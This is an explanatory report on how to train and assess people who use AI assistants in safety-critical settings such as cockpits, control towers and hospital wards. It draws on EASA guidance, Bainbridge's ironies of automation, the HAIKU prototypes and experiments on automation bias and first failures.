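# Training people to use AI assistants in safety-critical work, and judging when it is sufficient

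## What is user training for an AI assistant, and why is it hard to know when it is sufficient?

User training for an AI assistant is the teaching and practice that prepare a person to work with the assistant and to answer for what comes of it. An *AI assistant* here means a system that alerts, recommends or carries out steps for a person who remains responsible for the result. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, describes three prototypes that give an idea of the range. One steers a startled pilot towards the instruments that matter in a sudden emergency. Another works out a new destination with the crew when bad weather closes an airport. The third does repetitive tasks in a remote control tower, and can take certain actions unless the controller vetoes them. (In machine learning, "training"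 usually means fitting a model to data. Here it always means teaching the user.)

Much of the teaching covers *nominal behaviour*, which is how the assistant behaves when it works as its designers intended, in the conditions they designed it for. Users learn which screens and buttons to use and what the colours mean. This is fairly easy to teach and to check. It is much harder to prepare users for the assistant's errors, because they are rare and there is often no sign that one has occurred.

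### Levels of assistance

What a user has to learn depends on how much the assistant does. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out a scale for this in its March 2024 *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. The last column below applies the scale to a hospital ward, as an illustration that does not come from EASA.

| Level | What the system does | User's authority | A ward assistant at this level |
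|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers, organises or analyses information | Full | Shows a risk score for each bed |
| 1B | Supports the user's choice between actions | Full | Suggests calling a doctor |
| 2A | Carries out actions; the user can check every decision and stop every action | Full | Orders blood tests, which the nurse can cancel |
| 2B | Takes some decisions itself and shares out tasks with the user as events unfold | Partial | Rearranges the night's rounds as patients change |
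| 3A | Decides and acts; the user steps in after an alert | Limited | Adjusts oxygen flow and calls a remote nurse if something is wrong |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | Not applicable | Runs with no nurse |

In EASA's own examples, a pilot who accepts or corrects a suggested radio frequency is working with a 1B system, and an automatic landing that the pilot can abort is 2A. EASA classifies a system by the most it can do, so an assistant that only displays information nearly all the time may still be 2A, and its users need training for the few minutes when it acts.

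The user's job changes as the AI's level rises. At 1A the nurse interprets a number, at 1B she judges a proposal, and at 2A she has to catch a wrong action before it does harm. At 2B she must also keep track of which tasks are currently hers. The EUROCONTROL paper says the difference from today's cockpits begins between 2A and 2B, because pilots now train to take over when automation fails, whereas in collaboration the user and the AI depend on each other. At 3A she may have to deal with a problem without having followed what led to it.

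EASA is still revising the scale. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper for comment, extending the guidance to Level 3, where the user may be remote or absent. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, which EASA (2026) presented to a September conference of civil aviation directors, also lists a Level 0 for background analysis that no end user deals with directly. User training matters most from Level 1A to 2B, where a person clearly remains accountable, and at 3A to the extent that someone still has to answer the alert.

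### A ward assistant that goes wrong twice

In an invented case, one nurse looks after eight patients at night. An AI assistant reads each patient's pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen level. When it estimates that a patient is deteriorating, it raises an alert and suggests a response. For months it is nearly always right. Then on Tuesday the man in bed 4 develops sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the assistant raises no alert because the breathing rate in his record is four hours old. On Friday it raises an alert for the woman in bed 7 and suggests high-flow oxygen, because her finger probe has slipped. She is well, but she has a chronic lung disease, and too much oxygen could harm her.

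Both are *silent failures*, meaning wrong outputs or missing alerts that the assistant does not signal as faults. Each is also a *first failure* for this nurse, the first time she has met that kind of failure. If she misses the sepsis because nothing flagged it, she makes an *omission error*. If she turns up the oxygen on Friday because of the advice on the screen, she makes a *commission error* by acting on a wrong recommendation.

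Those two terms describe what happened, and two others are used to explain it. *Complacency* means checking an automated system less than its real reliability warrants. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when the system gives none, instead of looking for evidence oneself. Researchers disagree on where to draw the line between them. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) attributes both omission and commission errors to automation bias, and treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to both.

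Because the definition of complacency includes the word "warrants", a missed failure does not by itself prove that an operator was complacent. A nurse with eight patients cannot re-examine all of them every ten minutes, and if the assistant missed only one deterioration in ten thousand, perhaps she should not try. To judge whether she was complacent, one would have to know how much checking was reasonable given her other work, and the 2010 review finds complacency specifically when other tasks compete for the operator's attention.

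The same review reports that experts are affected as well as novices, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. These findings suggest that much user training would be futile, but they summarize only the studies available in 2010, and "simple practice" may not include *failure practice*, in which an instructor makes the assistant fail so that the user must notice and recover. Researchers have tested failure practice separately.

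The nurse should aim for *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting the assistant's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. She can fail by relying on it too much, which Parasuraman and Riley call "misuse" in their survey of how people use automation, or by ignoring every alert. Guidance for hospitals often describes the aim in terms of trust. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, for example, says that technology improves clinical decisions only if users' trust closely matches its reliability. Matching trust to reliability is sensible, but it doesn't ensure that the nurse follows the right alerts. Suppose 95 of 100 alerts are right, and she follows 95 but picks the five to ignore at random. Her trust matches the assistant's reliability exactly, but on average she still acts on nearly all of the five false alerts and ignores almost five real ones.

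To do better than chance, she needs some idea of which alerts to doubt. She gets this from her *mental model*, her working idea of what the assistant does, what data it uses, and where it goes wrong. If she knows that the assistant reads breathing rates from the record and not from the patient, an old entry for bed 4 is a reason to go and look. *Onboarding* is short training that shows a user where a particular assistant is reliable and where it is not. How well it can work depends on whether the assistant's errors follow a pattern that a person can learn. For general-purpose AI, the pattern is hard to learn. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes its capabilities as "jagged": as of February 2026, leading systems answered expert-level science questions but struggled with tasks such as counting the objects in an image. A user who assumes that an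 assistant good at hard tasks must also be good at easy ones will have the wrong mental model.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic argument against waiting for better assistants instead of training people comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial process plants with examples from the flight deck. Designers automate what they know how to automate, leaving the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks plus the general duties of monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argues that automation itself undermines the operator's ability to perform either duty.

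Operators need skill to take over from a machine, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After a long spell of watching a machine do the job, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Yet something has usually gone wrong by the time a person must step in, so taking over requires more skill than average. Knowledge also fades, since people retrieve best what they use often, and Bainbridge doubts that they retain much from classroom teaching without practical exercises. She notes that the first generation of supervisors were former manual operators, who relied on skills that their successors would never acquire.

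Operators also need to know the current state of the process. In her account, manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over in a hurry has no time to do this and decides on minimal information.

Monitoring is harder than it looks. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can watch instead, but operators won't notice that it has failed if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. And where a plant uses a computer because it makes better decisions than a person can, the operator has no good way to check each decision and can only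 judge whether it looks acceptable. This leads to what Bainbridge calls perhaps the final irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

This argument is based on other people's studies rather than an experiment, and it applies to some assistants more than others. The point about hand skills fits a chemical plant or an aircraft better than a risk score on a screen. Bainbridge allows that where alarms are frequent, operators get plenty of practice in their ordinary work. Similarly, a ward nurse who still takes observations by hand keeps some of her hand skills. But the problem did not seem temporary. Nearly thirty years later, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three fields that rely heavily on technology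 to identify where the ironies persist.

A little arithmetic shows what is at stake on the ward. Let *m* be the share of deteriorating patients that the assistant misses, and *c* the share of those misses that the nurses catch for themselves. The share that nobody notices is then

*m* × (1 − *c*).

Suppose an older assistant misses 20 patients in every thousand, and the nurses, who see its failures fairly often, catch 16 of those, so four go unnoticed. A new assistant misses only 10, but the nurses have got out of the habit of checking and catch five, so five go unnoticed. The new assistant misses half as many patients, but the *joint performance* (how well the person and the assistant do together, as against either alone) is slightly worse. These numbers are made up, and the catch rate may well fall by less in practice. The new assistant is an improvement if the nurses catch more than six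 in ten of its misses, which depends partly on their training.

### Three meanings of "trained"

When a hospital reports that its nurses "are trained" on an AI assistant, it may mean that they received training, that they learned what it taught, or that they can cope when the assistant is wrong.

An attendance register can show that training was delivered, and a quiz can show that, for example, most of the nurses know the assistant relies on recorded breathing rates. Neither shows whether a tired nurse at four in the morning, with no alert on her screen and two other patients calling, will walk over to bed 4. She may know the fact but not think of it. Bainbridge's point about classroom knowledge is a reason to expect this gap, because people don't readily recall during a task what they learned apart from it.

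In this report, training is *sufficient* if it leaves users able to cope with the assistant's errors well enough for a named task, a named assistant and a stated tolerable risk. Suppose a hospital tolerates four unnoticed deteriorations per thousand. Nurses who catch six in ten of the deteriorations that the newer assistant misses are sufficiently trained to use it. The same nurses are not sufficiently trained for the older assistant, because they would need to catch eight in ten of its misses to stay within the same tolerance. By this definition, "sufficiently trained in AI" has no definite meaning unless the task, assistant and tolerable risk are specified, regardless of any records the law may require an employer to keep.

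Coping is also the hardest of the three to observe. Suppose each nurse looks after 20 deteriorating patients a year. With an assistant that misses one in a hundred, she meets a missing alert about once in five years. A hospital that relies on ordinary work to show whether she can handle it will wait a long time, and may find out when a patient dies. Even then the evidence is poor, because a miss that she catches may never be recorded, and one that she doesn't catch can look like the natural course of an illness. The hospital can stage a failure instead of waiting, but a nurse who expects a test is more alert than usual, and once she has experienced one failure, later tests can't show how she would respond to her first.

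### What training cannot replace

Suppose the ward assistant shows the same green tile for "this patient is stable" and "no new data for four hours". A trainer could teach every nurse to open the record behind each green tile, but only some would do it, and only for a while. Training would help less than changing the tile so that the two states look different. Bainbridge argued that "automatic systems should fail obviously", and warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the process can no longer be controlled.

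Some assistants are also too opaque for training to help. The EUROCONTROL paper argues that when pilots cannot see how an AI system calculates its advice, no amount of theoretical training will let them follow the calculations unless the system also supplies an explanation they can use. EASA's September paper says that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that regulators should ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations as well as normal ones. EASA's 2024 guidance already asks applicants to write down what training and skill they assume in their users, and to describe scenarios in which the system does not perform as expected. Comparing the two descriptions can reveal that a design expects more of its users than real people can do.

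Bainbridge thought that even a well-practised operator could not usefully respond to failures that unfold within seconds and without warning. She wanted a reliable automatic response to these failures, whatever it cost, and thought that nobody should build the plant if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

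## What must users know and be able to do?

If training can only be sufficient for a particular task and assistant, its content has to come from that task and assistant too. A pilot won't learn from a general AI course where a diversion assistant gets its fuel figure. One way to find the content is to list everything the user does with the assistant, from switching it on to handing over to a colleague, and how the assistant could fail during each task. For each failure, training designers can then write down what the user would have to notice and should do next, and turn that into a skill an instructor can teach and an examiner can observe.

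Safety engineers already do the first half of this. *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) does it for ISA, an airport control tower assistant that works out the order in which aircraft should use a single runway. The work was part of HAIKU, the European research project behind the three aviation prototypes described earlier. The researchers drew a diagram of what the controller and ISA each do from moment to moment, then looked for what could go wrong with the procedures, equipment, surroundings and people. The method needs a designer, an AI developer, a human factors specialist and someone who has tried the assistant in a simulation or mock-up. Each analysis typically takes one to five days, plus preparation.

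Some of their findings bear directly on training. If the connection between ISA and the display fails, the sequence on the screen stops updating, and the controller may keep working from an old one. If a flying school starts unannounced flights, the new aircraft appear on the radar but not in ISA's sequence, and the controller has to add them by hand. A controller who takes over while the sequence is being reordered has to grasp the current order immediately.

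For the handover, Kirwan and colleagues recommended adding a short briefing about ISA to the checklist. For the other two problems, they mainly wanted changes to ISA, such as a way for the controller to see whether the connection is working. Fixing the design first is sensible, but users still have to notice what the designers add. Some participants in the first simulations missed the arrows that ISA already displayed when the sequence changed.

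The conference abstract *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teams in Aviation* lists training and operational readiness testing as the fifth of the project's six steps, but says that the paper concentrates on the first three. An example is therefore still needed to show how to get from a possible failure to a skill that users can be trained in.

### Working it through for a diversion assistant

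COMBI, HAIKU's diversion assistant, helps a two-pilot crew when their destination and back-up airport have both become unusable. Kirwan's *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* reports that a crew needs 12 to 15 minutes to find a suitable airport. They have to consider the remaining fuel, the runway, whether the airline has a maintenance or ground-handling contract there, and how the passengers would get home. COMBI proposes up to three airports in under a minute. The pilots can pick one, look into the reasons for the proposals, change the priorities, or ignore the list and find their own airport.

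The table below illustrates the method by applying it to COMBI. Pilots in the HAIKU simulations came across mistakes in the assistants' databases, but the other failures in the table are hypothetical.

| Task | Possible failure | What the crew must notice and do | Skill an examiner can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the priorities | An old setting puts passenger connections too high | Read the priorities before the list | States the current priorities and corrects a wrong one |
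| Recognise that a diversion is needed | COMBI does not start, although the destination is closing | Follow the weather without waiting for a prompt | Raises the diversion unprompted |
| Check fuel | COMBI uses an old fuel figure | Compare it with the gauges | Finds the mismatch before accepting |
| Check the runway | The database shows a closed runway as open | Ask air traffic control | Confirms the runway from a source that does not feed COMBI |
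| Compare options | The best airport is missing | Think of a candidate before looking at the list | Names one, and finds out why COMBI left it out |
| Override | All the proposals are unsuitable | Drop the list and choose another airport | Decides in time and tells the other pilot |
| Do without | COMBI stops in the middle of a diversion | Divide the search and use charts | Completes the diversion with enough fuel |
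| Report | The next crew will meet the same database error | Record the time, the inputs and the output | Writes a report from which someone else can reproduce the fault |

Setting the priorities is the only one of these tasks that an ordinary product course would be sure to cover. The others require users to know something about COMBI's data or to manage without it.

Pilots need to know what data the model uses and how old it might be, but not how the model turns it into a ranking. COMBI uses details of all European airports, changing weather information, the characteristics of the aircraft, the passenger list, the remaining fuel and the altitude. A pilot who knows this can work out some of its limits. Near the Moroccan coast, she would want to know whether COMBI considers African airports. If an aircraft had burst a tyre on the runway five minutes ago, she would doubt that COMBI's data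 included it.

#### Checking without redoing the work

It would be pointless to check COMBI by repeating the whole 12-minute search. A useful check has to be much quicker, so it has to aim lower. It can establish that an airport is safe, and leave open whether it is the best one. Fuel is an example. If the gauges show *F* kilograms, the engines burn *b* kilograms an hour and the airport is *t* hours away, the fuel left on landing is roughly

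*F* − *b* × *t*.

Suppose the gauges show 4,200 kg, the aircraft burns 2,400 kg an hour, and the proposed airport is 50 minutes away. The flight there will use 2,000 kg, leaving 2,200 kg. If COMBI predicts 3,400 kg on landing, its prediction is 1,200 kg too high. That is half an hour's fuel, so the assistant is probably using a fuel reading from half an hour ago. This estimate ignores wind and descent, but it is precise enough to catch an error of that size.

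The check works because the gauges are independent of COMBI's stored figure. Two screens that draw on the same airport database will agree even when the database is wrong, so a crew learns nothing about the runway by comparing them. Kirwan requires enough displays of critical functions, unfiltered by AI, for the user to verify the system's true state. The assistant's own explanation is weaker evidence. Kirwan regards such explanations as approximations that can probably never be completely trustworthy. They can still help users find which input to check. If COMBI's explanation for choosing an airport is its long runway, the crew knows to ask about the runway.

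None of this will reveal an airport that COMBI left out, which is why, in the table, pilots name a candidate of their own before they look at the list. This takes a few seconds and gives them something to compare the list with. If COMBI doesn't start at all, there is no output to check, so the crew can only catch the failure by following the weather themselves.

#### Overriding the assistant and managing without it

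Pilots can easily ignore COMBI, at least in principle, because nothing happens until they choose an airport. With ISA, the new sequence takes effect if the controller does nothing for a short time, so she has to learn how long she has, how to stop the change, and how to confirm that it has stopped. Her training also needs cases in which the assistant is right, including some where its advice looks odd at first. Otherwise, she could pass by rejecting every surprising suggestion, without learning to rely on the assistant appropriately.

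Doing the task without the assistant is harder than it sounds, even before any skill has faded. The controllers told the HAIKU researchers that they would probably use ISA when the workload was high, and that using it only part of the time would also protect their skills. If they use it this way, any failure of ISA will tend to come when traffic is heaviest, and practising without it in light traffic wouldn't prepare them for that. Kirwan warns of a similar case where a crew with a poor grasp of the situation suddenly loses its AI support and its workload jumps.

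#### Sharing the work and reporting faults

Airline crews already train in crew resource management, which covers leadership, decision-making and communication and teaches them to share out tasks and question each other. An assistant complicates this because two pilots who read the same recommendation may feel they have agreed when neither has checked it. To help prevent this, one pilot could estimate the fuel before seeing COMBI's figure while the other reads the list. Users also have to pass on doubts. If the day shift has stopped trusting one of ISA's inputs, it needs to tell the controller who takes over.

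Users also need to know how to report the AI's errors, partly because an error that a crew catches leaves little trace. If a crew notices a closed runway in COMBI's list, it lands somewhere else, and the wrong entry stays in the database. Kirwan expects existing reporting systems to need new categories for events that involve AI. But crews may be reluctant to use them. After an accident, a court might ask pilots why they followed faulty advice or why they rejected good advice, and they could be in trouble either way. An airline that wants reports has to teach crews what to write down and convince them that an honest mistake won't be held against them.

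### The training requirements in aviation

*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* contains 165 requirements in eight areas, phrased as questions for the people designing an assistant. (Its counts for the individual categories add up to 167.) Fifty-one overlap with EASA's guidance. Nine of the requirements concern new competencies and another nine concern new training needs, but the paper's main table, which prints only a selection, leaves out all eighteen. Kirwan explains that the prototypes were mostly at levels 3 to 6 on NASA's nine-level scale of technical maturity, and that questions about training normally come up from level 7 onwards.

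The most useful questions about training in that table are under errors and failures. They cover whether users have been trained on the AI's error modes and on how to verify its results, and whether they have seen examples of incorrect advice in simulator training. However, answering "yes" to them shows only that someone delivered the training.

Between December 2023 and January 2025, the HAIKU design teams went through the requirements for each prototype, usually in a day. For the assistant that helps startled pilots, they could not yet answer many of the questions about training and organisation. Pilots and controllers who took part in the simulations said they would want specialised training. The groups were small, with five pilots trying the startle assistant in the first round, twelve in the second, and twelve trying COMBI. Their request suggests that the assistants weren't self-explanatory,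 even to licensed professionals, though it doesn't show that specialised training would work.

One of the teams' answers deserves some suspicion. A single questionnaire item covers both whether users trust the AI without over-trusting it and whether anyone has taught them to recognise its malfunctions. The teams answered "yes", although they explained that users had not been taught this. They also reported that users noticed errors in all three sets of simulations, but this does not show that pilots can manage without the teaching. The pilots knew they were using prototypes, most of the errors came from faulty databases, and no unusual edge cases had come up. A pilot who has used a finished product for two years without trouble will be less suspicious, and the errors that remain may be harder to see.

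HAIKU did plan to go further. *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*, the European Commission's CORDIS page on the project's results, lists guidance on future workforce requirements and a "transformation map" of recommended training paths towards the competencies users will need. The project ended on 31 August 2025, according to the entry of the same title in TRIMIS, the Commission's transport research database. A few months earlier, Kirwan's paper still listed user training as a research priority.

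Leaving training until level 7 is a problem. Kirwan also warns that if designers bring in human factors too late, training becomes the only significant thing left to adjust, and that training people to operate a badly designed system is a poor strategy. A rough list of skills, drawn up at the first simulation, would help avoid this, because designers could still change the assistant if pilots couldn't make the checks on the list in the time they have.

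### What the competency lists rest on

Other researchers start from general competencies instead of particular failures. In *Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Single Pilot Operations Era*, Pechlivanis, Ziakkas and colleagues (2026) propose five for a pilot who flies with an AI copilot instead of a human one. The pilot should understand the AI's logic and limits, rely on it appropriately, communicate with it effectively, make ethical judgements while sharing control with it, and keep performing without a human colleague's support. They would teach appropriate reliance through scenarios that focus on failure, with the AI giving incomplete, late or conflicting recommendations.

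Communication is the only competency with performance figures. Pechlivanis and colleagues report that structured prompts, which state the intention and context of a request, improved "task success by 64%". That figure comes from a separate study by two of them and refers to a rise in an average score from 2.8 to 4.6, not to a 64% increase in tasks completed. They also report that structured prompts were associated with higher trust in the AI. Higher trust is welcome if the AI is right, but it could also make a pilot quicker to accept a wrong answer. The figures support teaching pilots to phrase requests well, but they don't show that this would make pilots better at noticing errors.

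Ziakkas, Sarikaya and Henneberry (2026), in *Training Challenges in Human – Artificial Intelligence (AI) Teaming in Aviation*, argue that training must cover confusion as well as nominal behaviour. Pilots using older automation might be unsure which mode it was in, whereas pilots using AI may know what it recommends but not why, and the confusion can go unnoticed until little safety margin is left. They want pilots to practise saying aloud that they are uncertain and how the output differs from what they expected. An examiner can hear a pilot do this, which makes it more useful than a general aim such as "critical thinking". But their case rests on qualitative analysis and expert argument, not measurements of pilots' performance.

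In a narrative review, Tremblay, de Hemptinne and colleagues list similar requirements for people who work with AI in general, including communication, coordination, adaptability and trust calibration, which they say "may" contribute to good collaboration. The overlap between the lists is some reassurance that they have not missed anything obvious. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the lists draw on much of the same older research on automation, and Ziakkas and Henneberry helped write both 2026 papers.

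A competency list for clinicians needs the same scrutiny. A list based on interviews with nurses can show what nurses find difficult, and a panel of experts can add problems the nurses have not met yet. But showing that a competency protects patients requires comparing how people with and without it perform on cases where the assistant is wrong.

A broad competency such as "knowing the assistant's limits" also requires different skills in different jobs. The ward nurse who spots an old breathing rate can go back to the bed, because she has the same patients for hours. An emergency department might use an assistant to suggest how urgently each new arrival needs a doctor. Staff there may have two minutes with a patient they have never met, and much of the relevant history may not be in the record. They might need to ask one question that the record can't answer, such as whether the pain is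 new, before accepting a low-urgency score. A general course on "AI limitations" could fail to teach either group the check it needs.

The team skills also differ, and a list that considered only a single user at a screen would omit them. On the ward, staff need to pass on doubts about the assistant when the shift changes. In the emergency department, they may have to tell the doctor within minutes, and a nurse who disagrees with a low score needs a recognised way to move the patient up the queue.

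### What language models and agents add

The HAIKU assistants do fairly narrow jobs, such as ordering aircraft on a runway. A language model produces text by predicting what comes next, and it can take on a much wider range of requests. Its users therefore have more to learn, starting with how to deal with fluently written errors.

When ISA's display freezes, a controller can compare it with the traffic outside, but a false sentence in a fluent summary is harder to spot. If a language model writes the ward's handover notes and includes "chest clear on both sides" for a patient whose chest nobody has examined, nothing in the sentence shows that it is false. The nurse can't check every sentence, so she needs to learn to pick out the ones that would change what she does and trace each to an entry in the record or to the patient. Kirwan adds that talking to such a system can feel like talking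 to a person, and that users who treat it as one may hand over some of their responsibility to it.

The answers may also vary with the wording of the question. "Is Lyon suitable?" and "What would rule out Lyon?" might give different impressions of the same airport. Pechlivanis and colleagues recommend drills in which pilots make a single request, such as a comparison of two ways of dealing with turbulence, and then judge the reply for accuracy, relevance and usefulness. Pilots could also practise asking for reasons against a plan as well as for it. Conflicting replies give the pilot a reason to check, but matching replies don't amount to a second opinion, because both came from the same model. Designers could reduce the need for this skill by offering a few tested requests as buttons, which in a cockpit may be better than teaching everyone to write prompts.

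Agents carry out a series of actions towards a goal, which makes supervision harder again. If each of 50 steps has a 99% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that the whole series is right is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

So about four runs in ten would contain at least one error, even though each step looks very reliable. Many of those errors may be harmless, and an agent may correct some of them itself. But nobody can check 50 steps carefully during an emergency, so the user has to decide beforehand which ones to check.

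Suppose a future version of COMBI could choose the airport, load the route, inform the airline and book buses for the passengers. If it chose an airport with a closed runway, the route and the buses would both match that choice, so checking only the last step would be unlikely to reveal the mistake to the crew. Kirwan raises a related concern that when people and several AI systems pass work to one another, a problem could travel unchecked past defences that used to be separate.

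The crew of such an aircraft would need to set limits before the agent starts, such as allowing it to prepare a route but not load it. They would check the fuel and runway data before the agent uses them, and would want it to pause before any action that is hard to undo. They would also have to practise stopping it halfway, when it may have told the airline about the diversion without changing the route, or changed the route without telling anyone. The pilots have to find out what it has done before they carry on by themselves.

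## Why can training on normal operation leave users unready for failures?

People don't use most of the skills in the COMBI table while the assistant works properly. Yet the easiest way to train them is with ordinary cases and a working assistant. A hospital might ask each nurse to go through 50 recorded patients with the ward assistant before using it on a real night shift. The nurses would become quicker and more confident, but the training might also unintentionally teach them that checking the assistant is a waste of time.

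Suppose a nurse takes half a minute to check the patient's record each time an AI assistant suggests calling a doctor. If the assistant is wrong once in 100 cases, she spends 50 minutes on checks for every error she finds. That could be worthwhile if the error would have killed someone. But she spends the half minute every time and sees the benefit only once in 100 cases, or never if the practice cases contain no errors.

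Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe this as a feedback loop. Correct advice raises users' trust, so they check less. As long as the aid stays right, checking less does no harm, which encourages them to check even less. A failure lowers their trust and leads them to check more again. If the aid never fails during training, nothing counters this decline in checking. Silent failures can even strengthen the habit, because if the assistant gets a practice case wrong and neither the nurse nor the instructor notices, the nurse will remember it as another case it got right.

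Fifty clean cases also give the nurse no chance to learn what a failure looks like or how to recover from it. McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2013), in *Understanding human management of automation errors*, divide the job into detecting, understanding and correcting the error. Even if she notices on Friday that the low oxygen reading doesn't fit the woman in bed 7, who is sitting up and chatting, she still has to work out that the probe has slipped, put it back, cancel the assistant's suggestion, and consider whether the same probe gave the assistant false readings earlier in the night.

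Learning may not be the whole explanation, since people's minds also wander when they have little to do. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews a simulator study in which pilots flew approaches and reported what they were thinking about. When they had more automation and nothing to do, they thought more about unrelated matters, although they could have been planning ahead. Gouraud and colleagues leave open whether complacency causes mind wandering or the other way round. If boredom is a large part of the problem, a nurse who knows exactly how the assistant fails could still miss a failure on a quiet night shift.

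### How many cases does it take to meet an error?

If an assistant is wrong in a share *p* of cases, and its errors are independent of each other, the chance that *n* practice cases contain no error is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With a 1% error rate and 50 training cases per nurse, about 60% of nurses would finish the course without encountering an error.

To have a 95% chance of meeting at least one, a nurse needs 299 cases. At five minutes each, that's about 25 hours of practice, and one error doesn't teach her much. Suppose the assistant's errors fall into five equally common kinds, such as old records, slipped probes and mixed-up patients. Each kind then turns up in 0.2% of cases, and the chance of meeting a given kind in 299 cases is

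1 − 0.998²⁹⁹ ≈ 45%.

So after 25 hours, it's slightly more likely than not that she has never seen the assistant misled by an old breathing rate.

| What the nurse should meet at least once, with 95% probability | Practice cases needed |
|---|---|
| Any error, at a 1% error rate | 299 |
| Any error that she notices, if she notices half of them | 598 |
| One given kind out of five | 1,497 |
| All five kinds | About 2,300 |
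| Any error, if the error rate falls to 0.1% | 2,995 |

The last row gives a numerical example of Bainbridge's irony. When an assistant is ten times as reliable, its users take about ten times as long to encounter an error.

Real errors are not independent. Old records are probably more common on busy nights, so a course built from quiet nights could contain fewer errors than average, and one built from tidy, hand-picked examples may contain none. But a trainer who knows what causes an error can pick cases where it occurred. The figures are a reason not to leave exposure to chance. They would matter less if users responded well to their first failure without earlier exposure, and psychologists have tested whether users do.

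### Missing advice and wrong advice

Much of the evidence comes from AutoCAMS, a computer simulation in which a person looks after a spacecraft's life-support system. The system normally keeps oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits automatically. Occasionally a valve, sensor or other component breaks, and a master alarm turns red. The operator has to find the cause, order the right repair, and control the affected part by hand during the minute the repair takes. In some versions, an automated aid offers a diagnosis. To check it, the operator clicks on tanks, flow meters and graphs. Each stays visible for ten seconds after a click, so the experimenters know what each person looked at.

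Wickens and colleagues used a process control simulation to compare two ways an aid can fail. Participants first worked through several trials with a perfect aid. Then, without warning, one group lost the aid and another received wrong advice from it. A control group never had an aid. While the aid worked, it made people faster and more accurate and reduced their workload. Losing it slowed them down and modestly reduced their accuracy. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

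Clegg, Wickens and colleagues give an idea of the size of the effect in *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, which used the same method with 49 people to study how time of day affects performance. Participants trained for 30 to 40 minutes, then did a short practice run in which the aid was right. The experimenters told them that the automation could fail and that they should verify its diagnoses. When participants returned two or three days later, 89% of their repair orders were correct when the aid was correct, 17% when it gave its first wrong diagnosis, and 66% when it then disappeared.

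Everyone in that experiment received the wrong advice first, so some of the recovery to 66% could have come from having just seen the aid fail. The study by Wickens and colleagues avoids this problem by using separate groups, and its results fall in the same order. This order makes sense because people who lose the aid know they have to do the diagnosis themselves, while wrong advice looks just like right advice.

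Clegg and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that missing alerts are the lesser danger on the ward, because the master alarm still worked when the aid was gone, so people knew there was a fault. The nurse in the sepsis case gets no alarm. An older study with 40 people, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), is a closer match. Participants flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while automation monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The automation caught a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, either high or low, while for others its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. Participants whose automation had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures.

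Gouraud and colleagues report that participants in this research detected over 70% of malfunctions when they did the monitoring by hand, and far fewer when they left it to the automation while doing the other tasks. The drop disappeared when watching the automation was their only task. So a nurse who practises in a quiet classroom with one simulated patient may check everything perfectly, but her instructor won't see how she will check when she has eight patients.

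### First failures and second failures

Researchers in Berlin ran an experiment with 88 engineering students to test two things the experiments above don't show: whether a long run of correct advice is worse than a short one, and whether people do better the second time. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) first reported the experiment, and the 2012 paper includes it as its second experiment, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

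The students had far more training than those in Clegg and colleagues' study. They spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand and then had to pass a 45-minute practical test. The aid was always right during practice, but the experimenters warned the students to cross-check every diagnosis. Half the students then received 5 correct diagnoses from the aid before the critical wrong one, and the other half received 20. Some students in each half had also received a wrong diagnosis at the very start.

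| Students who followed the critical wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| First failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Second failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nine of the 44 students who were encountering their first failure followed the wrong advice, compared with two of the 44 who had encountered one before. The difference is statistically significant, but it would not have been if one more student in the second group had followed the wrong advice.

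The researchers expected the length of the run to matter, but it made no significant difference. If each correct diagnosis made people check a little less, 20 should have done more harm than 5, but the numbers for first failures go the other way. Perhaps the run was too short. Manzey and colleagues note that a few hours in a laboratory have to stand in for effects that develop over months and years. Or the students may have been checking less from the start, since they rated their trust in the aid fairly high straight after the introduction. Either way, the evidence supports the feedback loop better as an explanation of trust, which did rise as the aid kept being right, than as an explanation of when people make mistakes.

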